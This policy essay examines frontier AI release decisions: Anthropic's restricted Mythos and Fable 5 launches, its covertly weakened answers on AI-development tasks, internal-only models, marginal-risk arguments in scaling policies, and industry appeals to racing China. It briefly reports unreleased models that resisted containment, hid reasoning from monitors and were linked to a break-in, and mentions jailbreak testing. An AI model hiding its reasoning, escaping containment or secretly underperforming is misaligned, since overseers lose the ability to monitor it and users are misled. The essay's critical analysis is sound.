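When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it charged $10 per million input tokens (short chunks of text) and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. It also made subscribers' access depend on its available capacity. This fits the cost explanation. But Anthropic announced at the same time that its safeguards were ready, so the timing of the release fits both the cost and safety explanations.

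Comparing two products better separates the safety explanation from the computing-cost explanation. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5, using the same underlying model at the same price but with some safeguards lifted. Anyone could buy Fable 5, while only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5. Safety can explain that difference in access, but computing cost can't. Cost may still have been a large part of why Anthropic released neither version in April.

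A publicity motive is harder to test. The results on exploits show that Anthropic did not invent the danger, but a true warning can also be good advertising. The leaked draft shows that Anthropic already planned to give defenders access first before the public knew the model existed. This is only weak evidence against a publicity motive, because the draft was itself an announcement. The sales Anthropic gave up by waiting are also weak evidence, because they may not have been worth much if the model was too expensive to serve widely.

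Some partners clearly gained commercially. Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell access to its models through their cloud services. AWS published *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) on the day of the announcement. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access could help them against competitors without it.

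Other facts fit this explanation badly. Anthropic's terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work, and one partner, Google, is among its main rivals in AI. Most of the launch partners make software or equipment that much of the world depends on, so a developer concerned only with safety would probably have chosen many of them too. In June, Anthropic's stated criterion for admission was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. A reviewer could check how consistently Anthropic applied this criterion by looking at the applicants it turned down.

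Safety and cost together explain the record better than either alone. The commercial benefits to partners seem more a consequence of the decision than its main purpose, but they are still a reason to check how Anthropic chose the partners.

### Releasing the model with safeguards

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would require highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet developed and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and described the model's safeguards as "robust enough". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* highlights the change of position since April, but the change within that week is more striking.

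The two statements may be compatible. In the first, Anthropic described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, and it may have decided that precision could wait. The safeguards on Fable 5 were deliberately imprecise. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse, passed most biology and chemistry questions and many cybersecurity questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user when they did. Anthropic accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests, and reported that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

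Anthropic also had a commercial reason not to wait. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, notes that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The timing makes the history of the safeguards worth checking, though it doesn't show that they were inadequate. If blunt safeguards were good enough in June, a reviewer applying the necessity stage of the proportionality test would ask whether they could have replaced the full restriction earlier. The reviewer should be able to find out from Anthropic's test records.

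Outsiders examined the safeguards before the release. Anthropic offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, and testers found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company shut both models down for everyone. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed the cause was a narrow jailbreak, which revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government had also asked OpenAI to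 limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Anthropic argued from a different baseline in June than in April. In April, it withheld a model because of what that model could do. In its June defence, it argued that safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market, which is an argument from marginal risk. Both arguments can be sound, since the safeguards were new and GPT-5.5 was available by June. But the marginal risk argument would become easier to make each time a competitor released a more dangerous model.

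Anthropic narrowed the safeguards in September, as it had promised. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), an update reduced interventions on medical and biological questions by 85%, and some users could see roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. The founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. The restrictions were therefore hurting Anthropic commercially, which is some evidence that it believed in them.

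### Fable 5's limits on AI development

Another restriction on Fable 5 put more of the burden on other people. The launch announcement did not mention it, but a paragraph in the 319-page system card disclosed that the model would give weaker help with building advanced AI. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, quotes the paragraph in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The restriction covered, for example, requests about AI chip design and the systems used to train large language models.

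Users were told when a weaker model was answering cybersecurity or biology requests, but they were not told about the restriction here. Fable 5 itself would answer, after Anthropic had made it less effective by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or using a lightly retrained version. A user could mistake a deliberately poor answer for the best the model could produce. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

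Anthropic's stated reason was that the model might help other developers more quickly build systems as risky as Anthropic's own, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It admitted that it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also pointed out that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. The restriction therefore addressed a safety concern and also enforced a commercial term.

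Criticism came quickly, partly from people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told his followers that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Lambert accepted the visible limits on cybersecurity and biology as consistent, but thought the hidden limit had far more to do with protecting Anthropic's lead. Within about a day, Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible. A spokesperson told Goldman "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

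Hiding a restriction could improve safety, because people find it harder to get around a block they can't see. But Anthropic had made its blocks visible for hacking and biological weapons, where evasion would be at least as dangerous, and it gave up the secrecy almost at once. Both facts suggest that secrecy wasn't necessary. Besides annoying users, secrecy could have led researchers who measured the model's abilities in AI development to publish misleading results without knowing it. The figure of 0.03% is a poor measure of these burdens, because the affected users were the people who study and build such systems.

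Making the limits visible removed the deception but left the limits in place. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more unequal. This objection is strong if Anthropic aimed to slow AI development in general, but weaker against its stated aim of not helping developers with poor safeguards.

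But that narrower aim should lead to a narrower restriction. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic announced vetted access for security organisations and biologists whose work the safeguards would otherwise block. If poor safeguards are the problem, it could offer the same access to AI developers and academic researchers who can show good ones. A developer that mainly wanted to hinder rivals would be reluctant to do this, because the laboratories with the best safeguards include its strongest competitors. How Anthropic treats a rival with safeguards as good as its own would therefore be better evidence of the restriction's purpose than its stated reason. Whether a company may lawfully exclude rivals this way is a separate question for competition law.

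### Keeping the strongest models for internal use

Howard's objection becomes more serious if a developer doesn't release its best model to anyone. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, according to more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates. Some people in and around the companies discussed reserving future frontier models for internal use. Others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

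Restricting a model to internal use reduces some dangers. Criminals can't jailbreak a model they can't access, and defenders gain time, as they did with Mythos Preview. Under one proposal, companies would withhold the models but offer products based on them for business, science and mathematics, so the public would still get some of the benefits.

"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. Withholding a model is not enough mainly because some of the danger comes from the model itself, not its users. Mills's sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and that hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Unreleased models were also responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing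 AI models. Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before widespread internal use, the first time it had done so, but still found problems in its safety processes after staff had begun using the model.

An internal model also gives its owner an advantage that nobody else can buy. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. A company could use the same abilities to improve its next model, with fewer outsiders able to notice problems. Curl's maintainers could dispute the claims about Mythos Preview because they had seen its results on their own code. Outsiders cannot check claims about a purely internal model this way unless the developer invites them.

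A reviewer should therefore ask why the developer thinks the model is too dangerous to release. Extensive internal use is consistent with a concern that strangers would misuse the model, but if the concern is that nobody knows how to control it, as Mills's sources suggest, the developer should be restricting its own staff as well. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, which is a restriction of that kind. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but slower releases don't limit how OpenAI uses the models in the meantime.

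## Continuing because rivals will not stop

A developer that thinks its own models are dangerous may still go on building them, on the grounds that its rivals will build theirs anyway. This reason needs especially close checking, because it favours the developer's sales and could excuse almost any level of danger. But it is also a serious argument, with five steps:

1. The risk to the public comes from all developers together, so the total matters more than any one company's share.
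2. If one developer pauses, the others will carry on.
3. Careful developers are the likeliest to pause, so a pause hands the lead to less careful ones, who then set the pace.
4. A developer that has fallen behind can do less useful safety research and has less influence on its industry and on governments.
5. A lone pause may therefore leave the public facing more risk than before.

The first step is hard to dispute, but the next three are predictions about particular companies. Governments might respond to a pause by restraining every developer. The company that pauses might be no more careful than its rivals, and if it drops safeguards to keep up with them, it becomes less careful. The length of the pause also matters, because a developer with a six-month lead can stop for almost six months without losing it.

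### What one more developer adds

Absolute risk is the total risk that a developer's model poses, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is only what the model adds to the risk from rivals' models. The two can be almost equal or very different, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose five developers each pose an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, perhaps because each might separately lose control of its own model. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.90%. With only four developers, it is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.94%. The fifth developer therefore adds 0.96 percentage points, nearly the full 1% risk it would pose alone, so the existence of four rivals hardly excuses its decision to continue.

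Now suppose that the danger comes from a single terrorist group, which has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with the help of any of the five models. The group needs only one model, and any of the five would work equally well. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would not change the risk, so its marginal risk is zero. But if all five withdrew their models, the risk would fall to zero. The five developers together therefore create the whole 1% risk, even though their marginal risks add up to zero.

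| How the risks relate | Total with four developers | Total with five | What the fifth adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.94% | 4.90% | 0.96 points |
| Half independent, half shared | 2.48% | 2.96% | About 0.5 points |
| Perfect substitutes | 1.00% | 1.00% | Nothing |

Misuse is closer to the bottom row, although attackers would prefer the most capable or least guarded model. Loss of control is closer to the top row, but companies that train their models in similar ways may produce the same flaw. The order of release also matters, because among perfect substitutes the first model adds the whole 1% and later ones add nothing. A developer therefore can't use this argument to justify a dangerous ability that no rival's model has yet.

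In the same example, if the risks are independent and one developer pauses while the others stay at 1% each, the total risk falls from 4.90% to 3.94%. For the pause to increase the total, the other four would each have to rise above about 1.25%, or one of them would have to rise above about 1.99% while the rest stayed at 1%. This is possible, since a company rushing to take over the lead might well double its risk. But "our rivals will not stop" is an incomplete reason to continue. The developer also has to argue that its pause would make its rivals more dangerous, or that by pausing it would lose something valuable enough to justify the risk it adds by continuing.

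### How Anthropic applied the argument

Anthropic made this argument the basis of its frontier safety framework in February 2026. It had previously promised to keep absolute risk at an acceptable level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. The natural reading was that Anthropic would pause if it could not put those measures in place.

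Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore changed the policy in response to a race it expected, which is harder for an outsider to check than one already under way.

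The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, such as the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Several stronger measures planned for future models became recommendations. One is a security standard from the research organisation RAND, meant to stop even states from stealing a model. Another concerns models that can automate AI research. GovAI explains that Anthropic had promised to write an "affirmative case" showing how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic now only recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, and only for more capable models than that.

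But the old promise was never absolute. The original 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version made this exception much broader. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

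GovAI sees Anthropic's new default as the main change in the policy. The old policy started from strong safeguards for future models, which Anthropic could weaken if a rival failed to match them. The new one starts from a lower level, and Anthropic promises more only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. This also reverses the burden of proof, because Anthropic once needed evidence that a rival was dangerous before it could relax its safeguards and now needs evidence about its rivals before it has to strengthen them.

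### What Anthropic must explain when it relies on marginal risk

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires extra explanation in its risk reports under two conditions: the company has judged the risk from such AI systems across the industry to be high, and its decision to proceed rests at least partly on marginal risk. The report must then cover four subjects:

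- Competitors: what Anthropic knows about how its current and future models and safeguards compare with theirs.
- Role in the assessment: how these comparisons affected its judgement of the risk.
- Benefits: what, if anything, the world gains if Anthropic keeps its existing models available or advances the frontier, including for safety research and policy.
- Advocacy: what Anthropic has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation.

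If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (outside trustees who elect some of the directors) must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) approve it themselves.

These requirements would improve on most public statements about competition, which rarely specify how much a rival's behaviour affected a decision. The duty to describe advocacy is particularly useful because a reviewer can compare a company's stated reason for continuing with its lobbying record. A company that continues only because developers are not all required to stop should be asking governments to impose that requirement.

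But Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions apply. If it judges the industry's risk to be moderate, it does not have to give any of the four explanations. It does not define "major" or specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role, and outside review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small, and this safeguard is harder to avoid. If all five developers in the terrorism example had made and kept this promise, each would have had to report a 1% risk instead of zero.

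### Anthropic's three commitments about competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, two of which involve "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the overall rate of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
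|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
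| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The commitment about having the lead follows sensibly from the argument, because a company that is far ahead can't blame its rivals for its pace. In the commitment about safe competitors, Anthropic offers to be as careful as its rivals if they all show that they are careful.

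Most real races would fall between these two situations. Suppose that Anthropic and four rivals have highly capable models, and that three of the rivals have excellent safeguards while the fourth has poor ones. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it has no clear lead and one competitor can't argue that its models are safe. Uncertainty also removes the duty, because both commitments require clear or strong evidence. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the three commitments don't cover, but outsiders can't enforce or easily test that intention.

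### How other developers' clauses compare

A competitor clause lets a developer change its safeguards depending on what rivals do. The most explicit one is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company confirmed in May 2026 was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a system with dangerous capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim.

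Most of these conditions leave public evidence, which makes them useful to an outside reviewer. They are also stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI has to wait until a rival has acted. But OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it assesses whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to this routine assessment. A reviewer should therefore check whether rivals' behaviour influenced a decision even when OpenAI has made no announcement.

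Google DeepMind also considers rivals in its ordinary assessment. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), a model with dangerous abilities may be acceptable to release partly because similar models are already public. The company reasons that if those models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It lists this factor for misuse but not in the matching provision on models that could automate AI research. That is consistent with judging a release by the risk it adds, since one model can most easily substitute for another in cases of misuse. However, Google DeepMind may also judge its protection against theft adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. If every developer used that standard, all of them could settle on the same poor level of security.

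Meta's earlier framework built an even stronger comparison into its definition of danger. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes Meta's test in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) as whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. None of the five interchangeable models in the terrorism example would have met that threshold, because none would uniquely enable anything. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, published in April 2026, the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, and all five could do that. Meta still compares each model with a "reference class" of similar ones, including other companies', but it describes these comparisons as a way to anticipate risks and choose tests, which is different from treating rivals' poor safeguards as permission.

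| Developer | How rivals affect its safeguards | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It promises the strongest measures only if it leads or its competitors are also safe | Four explanations, and approval by the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI | It may adjust requirements after confirming that a rival lacks comparable safeguards | No meaningful increase in overall risk, public acknowledgement, and safeguards better than the rival's |
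| Google DeepMind | It may count similar public models when it decides whether misuse risk is acceptable | None in the provision itself |
| Meta | It compares its model with similar ones to anticipate risks and choose tests | It publishes test results for the comparable models |

Several developers use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards at all. OpenAI compares how much its model helps a novice make known biological weapons with how much the tools available in 2021 would help. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the version of Google DeepMind's framework that METR quotes uses a baseline without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, a rival's reckless release can't make a developer's own model count as harmless, though it can weaken the case for particular safeguards.

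### GovAI's criticisms and its more favourable view

In their GovAI analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund accept that the collective action problem is real but think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought intense public scrutiny and possibly regulation, while keeping it would have sent a credible warning because of the sacrifice involved. They do not expect the same effect from a risk report that calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies proceeding.

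Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reporting. Many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and in December 2025 METR found that 8 of the 12 published policies included conditions for halting development. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more commitments without waiting for anyone, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval for its most capable models. These measures would be a small burden and would not give a rival the lead, so the competitive argument doesn't explain their absence. They also find that Anthropic has done less to obtain stronger regulation than its own reasoning implies it should.

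Their overall view nevertheless became more positive as they studied the change. They compare three courses open to Anthropic:

- It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which in its view would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research.
- It could have kept the promise and used the exception for dangerous rivals, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.
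- It could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks, which is what it did.

Williams and Freund prefer the last option because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They also value a new public list of safety goals and the risk reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally.

Their comparison is persuasive about honesty, but the incentive they describe remains. Anthropic can still avoid extra explanation and approval by finding that the industry's risk is not high, or that marginal risk played only a minor part. The incentive is weaker because an unwelcome finding now leads to paperwork and a board vote instead of a pause.

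### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, argues that a company should not bind itself to pause if it can't say in advance when pausing would be wise. He also thinks some of the old requirements were out of reach. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next danger thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. Staff therefore had an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold.

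On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold that would have required an affirmative case about automated research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy abolished the requirement. The timing fits Karnofsky's account that the rule was distorting the company's judgement. It also fits a less flattering account, that the company removed the rule just before it would have begun to matter. But Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February, so it had already done some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

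Karnofsky disagrees with GovAI about the effect of a lone pause. He expects that pausing in the current political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks governments would listen more to a company asking for restraint if it were winning the race. Both views are guesses about politics. Karnofsky's is convenient for Anthropic. That doesn't make it wrong, but it means the company can always find a reason to postpone a pause until it is further ahead.

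He does not rule out a unilateral pause, and has written a private document about the circumstances that might justify one. Publishing it would help reviewers a great deal, even if Anthropic treated its contents as examples rather than promises. For now, outsiders must trust that such circumstances exist and that Anthropic would recognise them.

### Mowshowitz's objection about trust

Some critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but object to how Anthropic treated the people who had relied on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even if breaking it is the right decision. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice, but he thinks the reversal will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each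 other's commitments.

Much of Mowshowitz's case concerns what Anthropic's employees told people outside the company. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company whom he quotes at length, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic like a sailor tied to a mast. Habryka says these assurances helped the employees justify working there. The policy did state that Anthropic could revise it, and the exception for dangerous rivals was public. Even so, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, agrees that the early text and many employees' statements made the promises sound far firmer than they were, and that this deserves criticism. He includes himself among those who acted poorly.

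Thomas also recalls that in January 2025 many staff could see early discussion of something like the new approach. Four months later, Anthropic was still publicly describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy. The discussion doesn't show that Anthropic had already decided to change the policy, and the board approved the change only shortly before its release. But a reviewer checking whether the company's statements were consistent would want to see the internal drafts, because the public could not have known that the promise was in doubt.

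Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He said Anthropic was committed to doing as well as its competitors or better if they were all transparently doing the right thing. Mowshowitz replies that a company that has just dropped one commitment should call the next an intention. He adds that matching rivals is a poor standard if they are dangerous, and that Anthropic now seems willing to reach dangerous capabilities first, when the risk it adds may not be small.

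This objection matters because the competitive argument depends on trust. Anthropic says that it can't be careful alone but would be careful together with others. Its offer to match safe competitors can only influence them if they believe it. If a promise lasts only until it becomes expensive, rivals have little reason to slow down, and Anthropic's prediction that they will not stop is more likely to come true. Mowshowitz has said that if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself, he will publicly admit he was wrong.

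### What a reviewer would need to know about rivals

A reviewer of this kind of decision also has to assess the company's rivals. The most basic questions are how capable their models are and how soon they will improve. Public tests answer these questions for released models, but rivals may be using much stronger ones internally. Karnofsky concedes that even Anthropic finds it very hard to know the state of its competitors' safeguards and, to a significant extent, their capabilities.

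Outsiders can test some of a rival's safeguards by trying to make its public model help with something dangerous, but they need the rival's cooperation to test its protection against theft or its monitoring of internal models. OpenAI's ordinary assessment of baseline risk uses "any public evidence" of other companies' safeguards. That is sensible given what OpenAI can know, but a rival that has good safeguards and publicizes them poorly could look careless. This mistake would benefit the developer under review, because rivals that look careless strengthen its case for continuing.

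The reviewer would also need to know how far the risks overlap and what rivals would do if the developer paused. Tests can help measure the overlap, for example by showing whether two models give the same assistance with the same dangerous task. The reaction to a pause is much harder to establish because it depends on rivals' private plans, their investors and governments, and the rivals themselves may not know what they would do. A reviewer can look at what happened after past delays, but a rival's response to a delayed product may be weak evidence of how it would respond to a halt in training.

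Even perfect information about one company's marginal risk would not be enough to address the risk that developers create together. In the terrorism example, five separate reviewers could each examine one developer, correctly find that its model adds no risk, and approve it, yet the 1% risk would remain. To address it, someone would need authority over all five developers, or the developers would need to agree to act together.

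A reviewer without such authority can still ask the developer to show how much more dangerous its rivals would have to become before a pause did more harm than good, and what evidence suggests that they would. The reviewer can also ask why a three-month delay, or a limit on internal use, would make the developer lose its lead. A developer that can't answer may still have good reasons to continue, but the reviewer should then disregard the argument about rivals and judge the decision on the model's absolute risk and benefits.

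## Appeals to national competitiveness

Developers also cite rivals when they want something from a government. The rival is then usually China, and the developer wants relief from a law instead of an excuse for weaker safeguards of its own. Such a competitiveness justification has four premises:

- Race: the United States and China are competing for the lead in AI.
- Stakes: it matters a great deal which of them is ahead.
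- Effect: the requested measure would protect or extend the American lead.
- Balance: that gain is worth more than what other people would lose.

The justification needs all four premises. Most public argument concerns the race and its stakes, but those premises don't show that any particular law would affect the race. Someone can regard China as a dangerous rival and still doubt that an American copyright rule would help China.

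### OpenAI's request on copyright

In early 2025 the White House asked for proposals for an AI Action Plan and received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, warned in the company's submission that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He cited R1, a model the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released in January, as evidence. Among other things, OpenAI wanted the federal government to preserve AI models' ability to learn from copyrighted material.

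The American doctrine of fair use permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent, and courts had not yet settled whether it covers training an AI model. Lehane argued that American developers were at a disadvantage because Chinese developers were unlikely to respect copyright and probably had all the same data already. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy* (2025) reproduces the central passage, in which OpenAI says that if Chinese developers have "unfettered access to data" and American companies cannot rely on fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

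This passage compares free access with no access. But a company that loses fair use can still buy licences, use works whose copyright has expired, or pay people to write new material. The effect on the lead therefore depends on what licences would cost and how much worse a model would be without the works that nobody will license. OpenAI knows more about both than almost anyone outside the industry, so a reviewer should ask it for figures.

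A later case gives a rough idea of what a developer can afford. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that the training itself was fair use, so the case doesn't test OpenAI's scenario. But Anthropic paid a very large bill for data and stayed in front. On 3 December 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

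Lehane also argued that restrictions would do little for authors if Chinese developers used their work anyway. This is a fair point about Chinese models. But American developers are among the richest potential buyers of licences, and without restrictions authors would lose those payments whatever happened in China.

OpenAI gave the same reason for many other proposals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and finds that OpenAI used China to justify every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centres and more government use of AI. Some of these measures may well help the American lead, but citing China for all of them does little to show which ones would.

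### The campaign against state AI laws

In the same submission, Lehane complained about 781 AI bills in state legislatures. He proposed that developers cooperate voluntarily with the federal government, for example on testing, in return for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption. Lehane argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, and that compliance may "hinder our economic competitiveness and undermine our national security". In its own submission, Google asked for federal policy to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". It also wanted data to remain accessible for AI training, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025).

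In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a much broader measure, which would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. California House Democrats objected that this moratorium would undo protections such as rules on telling patients when a medical provider uses AI to communicate with them. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that the moratorium could eliminate state laws in several areas without putting federal ones in their place.

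Supporters defended the whole moratorium by pointing to China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that the leader of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China" and that advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, but the campaign continued. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) named OpenAI, Meta and Google among the companies pressing the White House and Congress that August. In January 2026, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) made a narrower request, asking Congress to override certain state laws temporarily while developing a national framework.

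The premise that state laws affect the lead holds for only some of them. A law requiring developers to test a frontier model before release might delay it and so could plausibly affect the lead, but a law requiring clinics to tell patients about their use of AI could not. The moratorium covered both kinds of law, so it would fail the necessity stage of the proportionality test. OpenAI's own proposal shows that a narrower measure was available.

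The number of bills is also weak evidence of a burden, because most bills never become law. Bloomberg Government counted five states that had passed significant AI laws by August 2025. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who favour preemption, wrote cautiously that state rules "could undermine" American innovation while competition with China intensifies, in a passage quoted in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*. They may be right, but a reviewer would want to know how large the effect would be.

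The complaint about a patchwork of testing rules is stronger, because following many different rules costs more than following one, and small companies can least afford it. But this supports a single federal rule, which the moratorium did not contain. The complaint also does not depend on competition with China.

### Whether there is a race, and to what

In 2017 China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and its companies compete with American ones. American developers often make the more specific claim that China is racing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

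China's public plans give little support to the claim that its government is racing to build AGI. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national strategy, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths towards AGI. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. But the heads of several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Published plans also can't rule out a secret programme.

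Developers have previously made claims about foreign competition that were wrong, or that they could not prove. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The episode is a reason to ask for evidence when a company describes a foreign programme that outsiders cannot observe.

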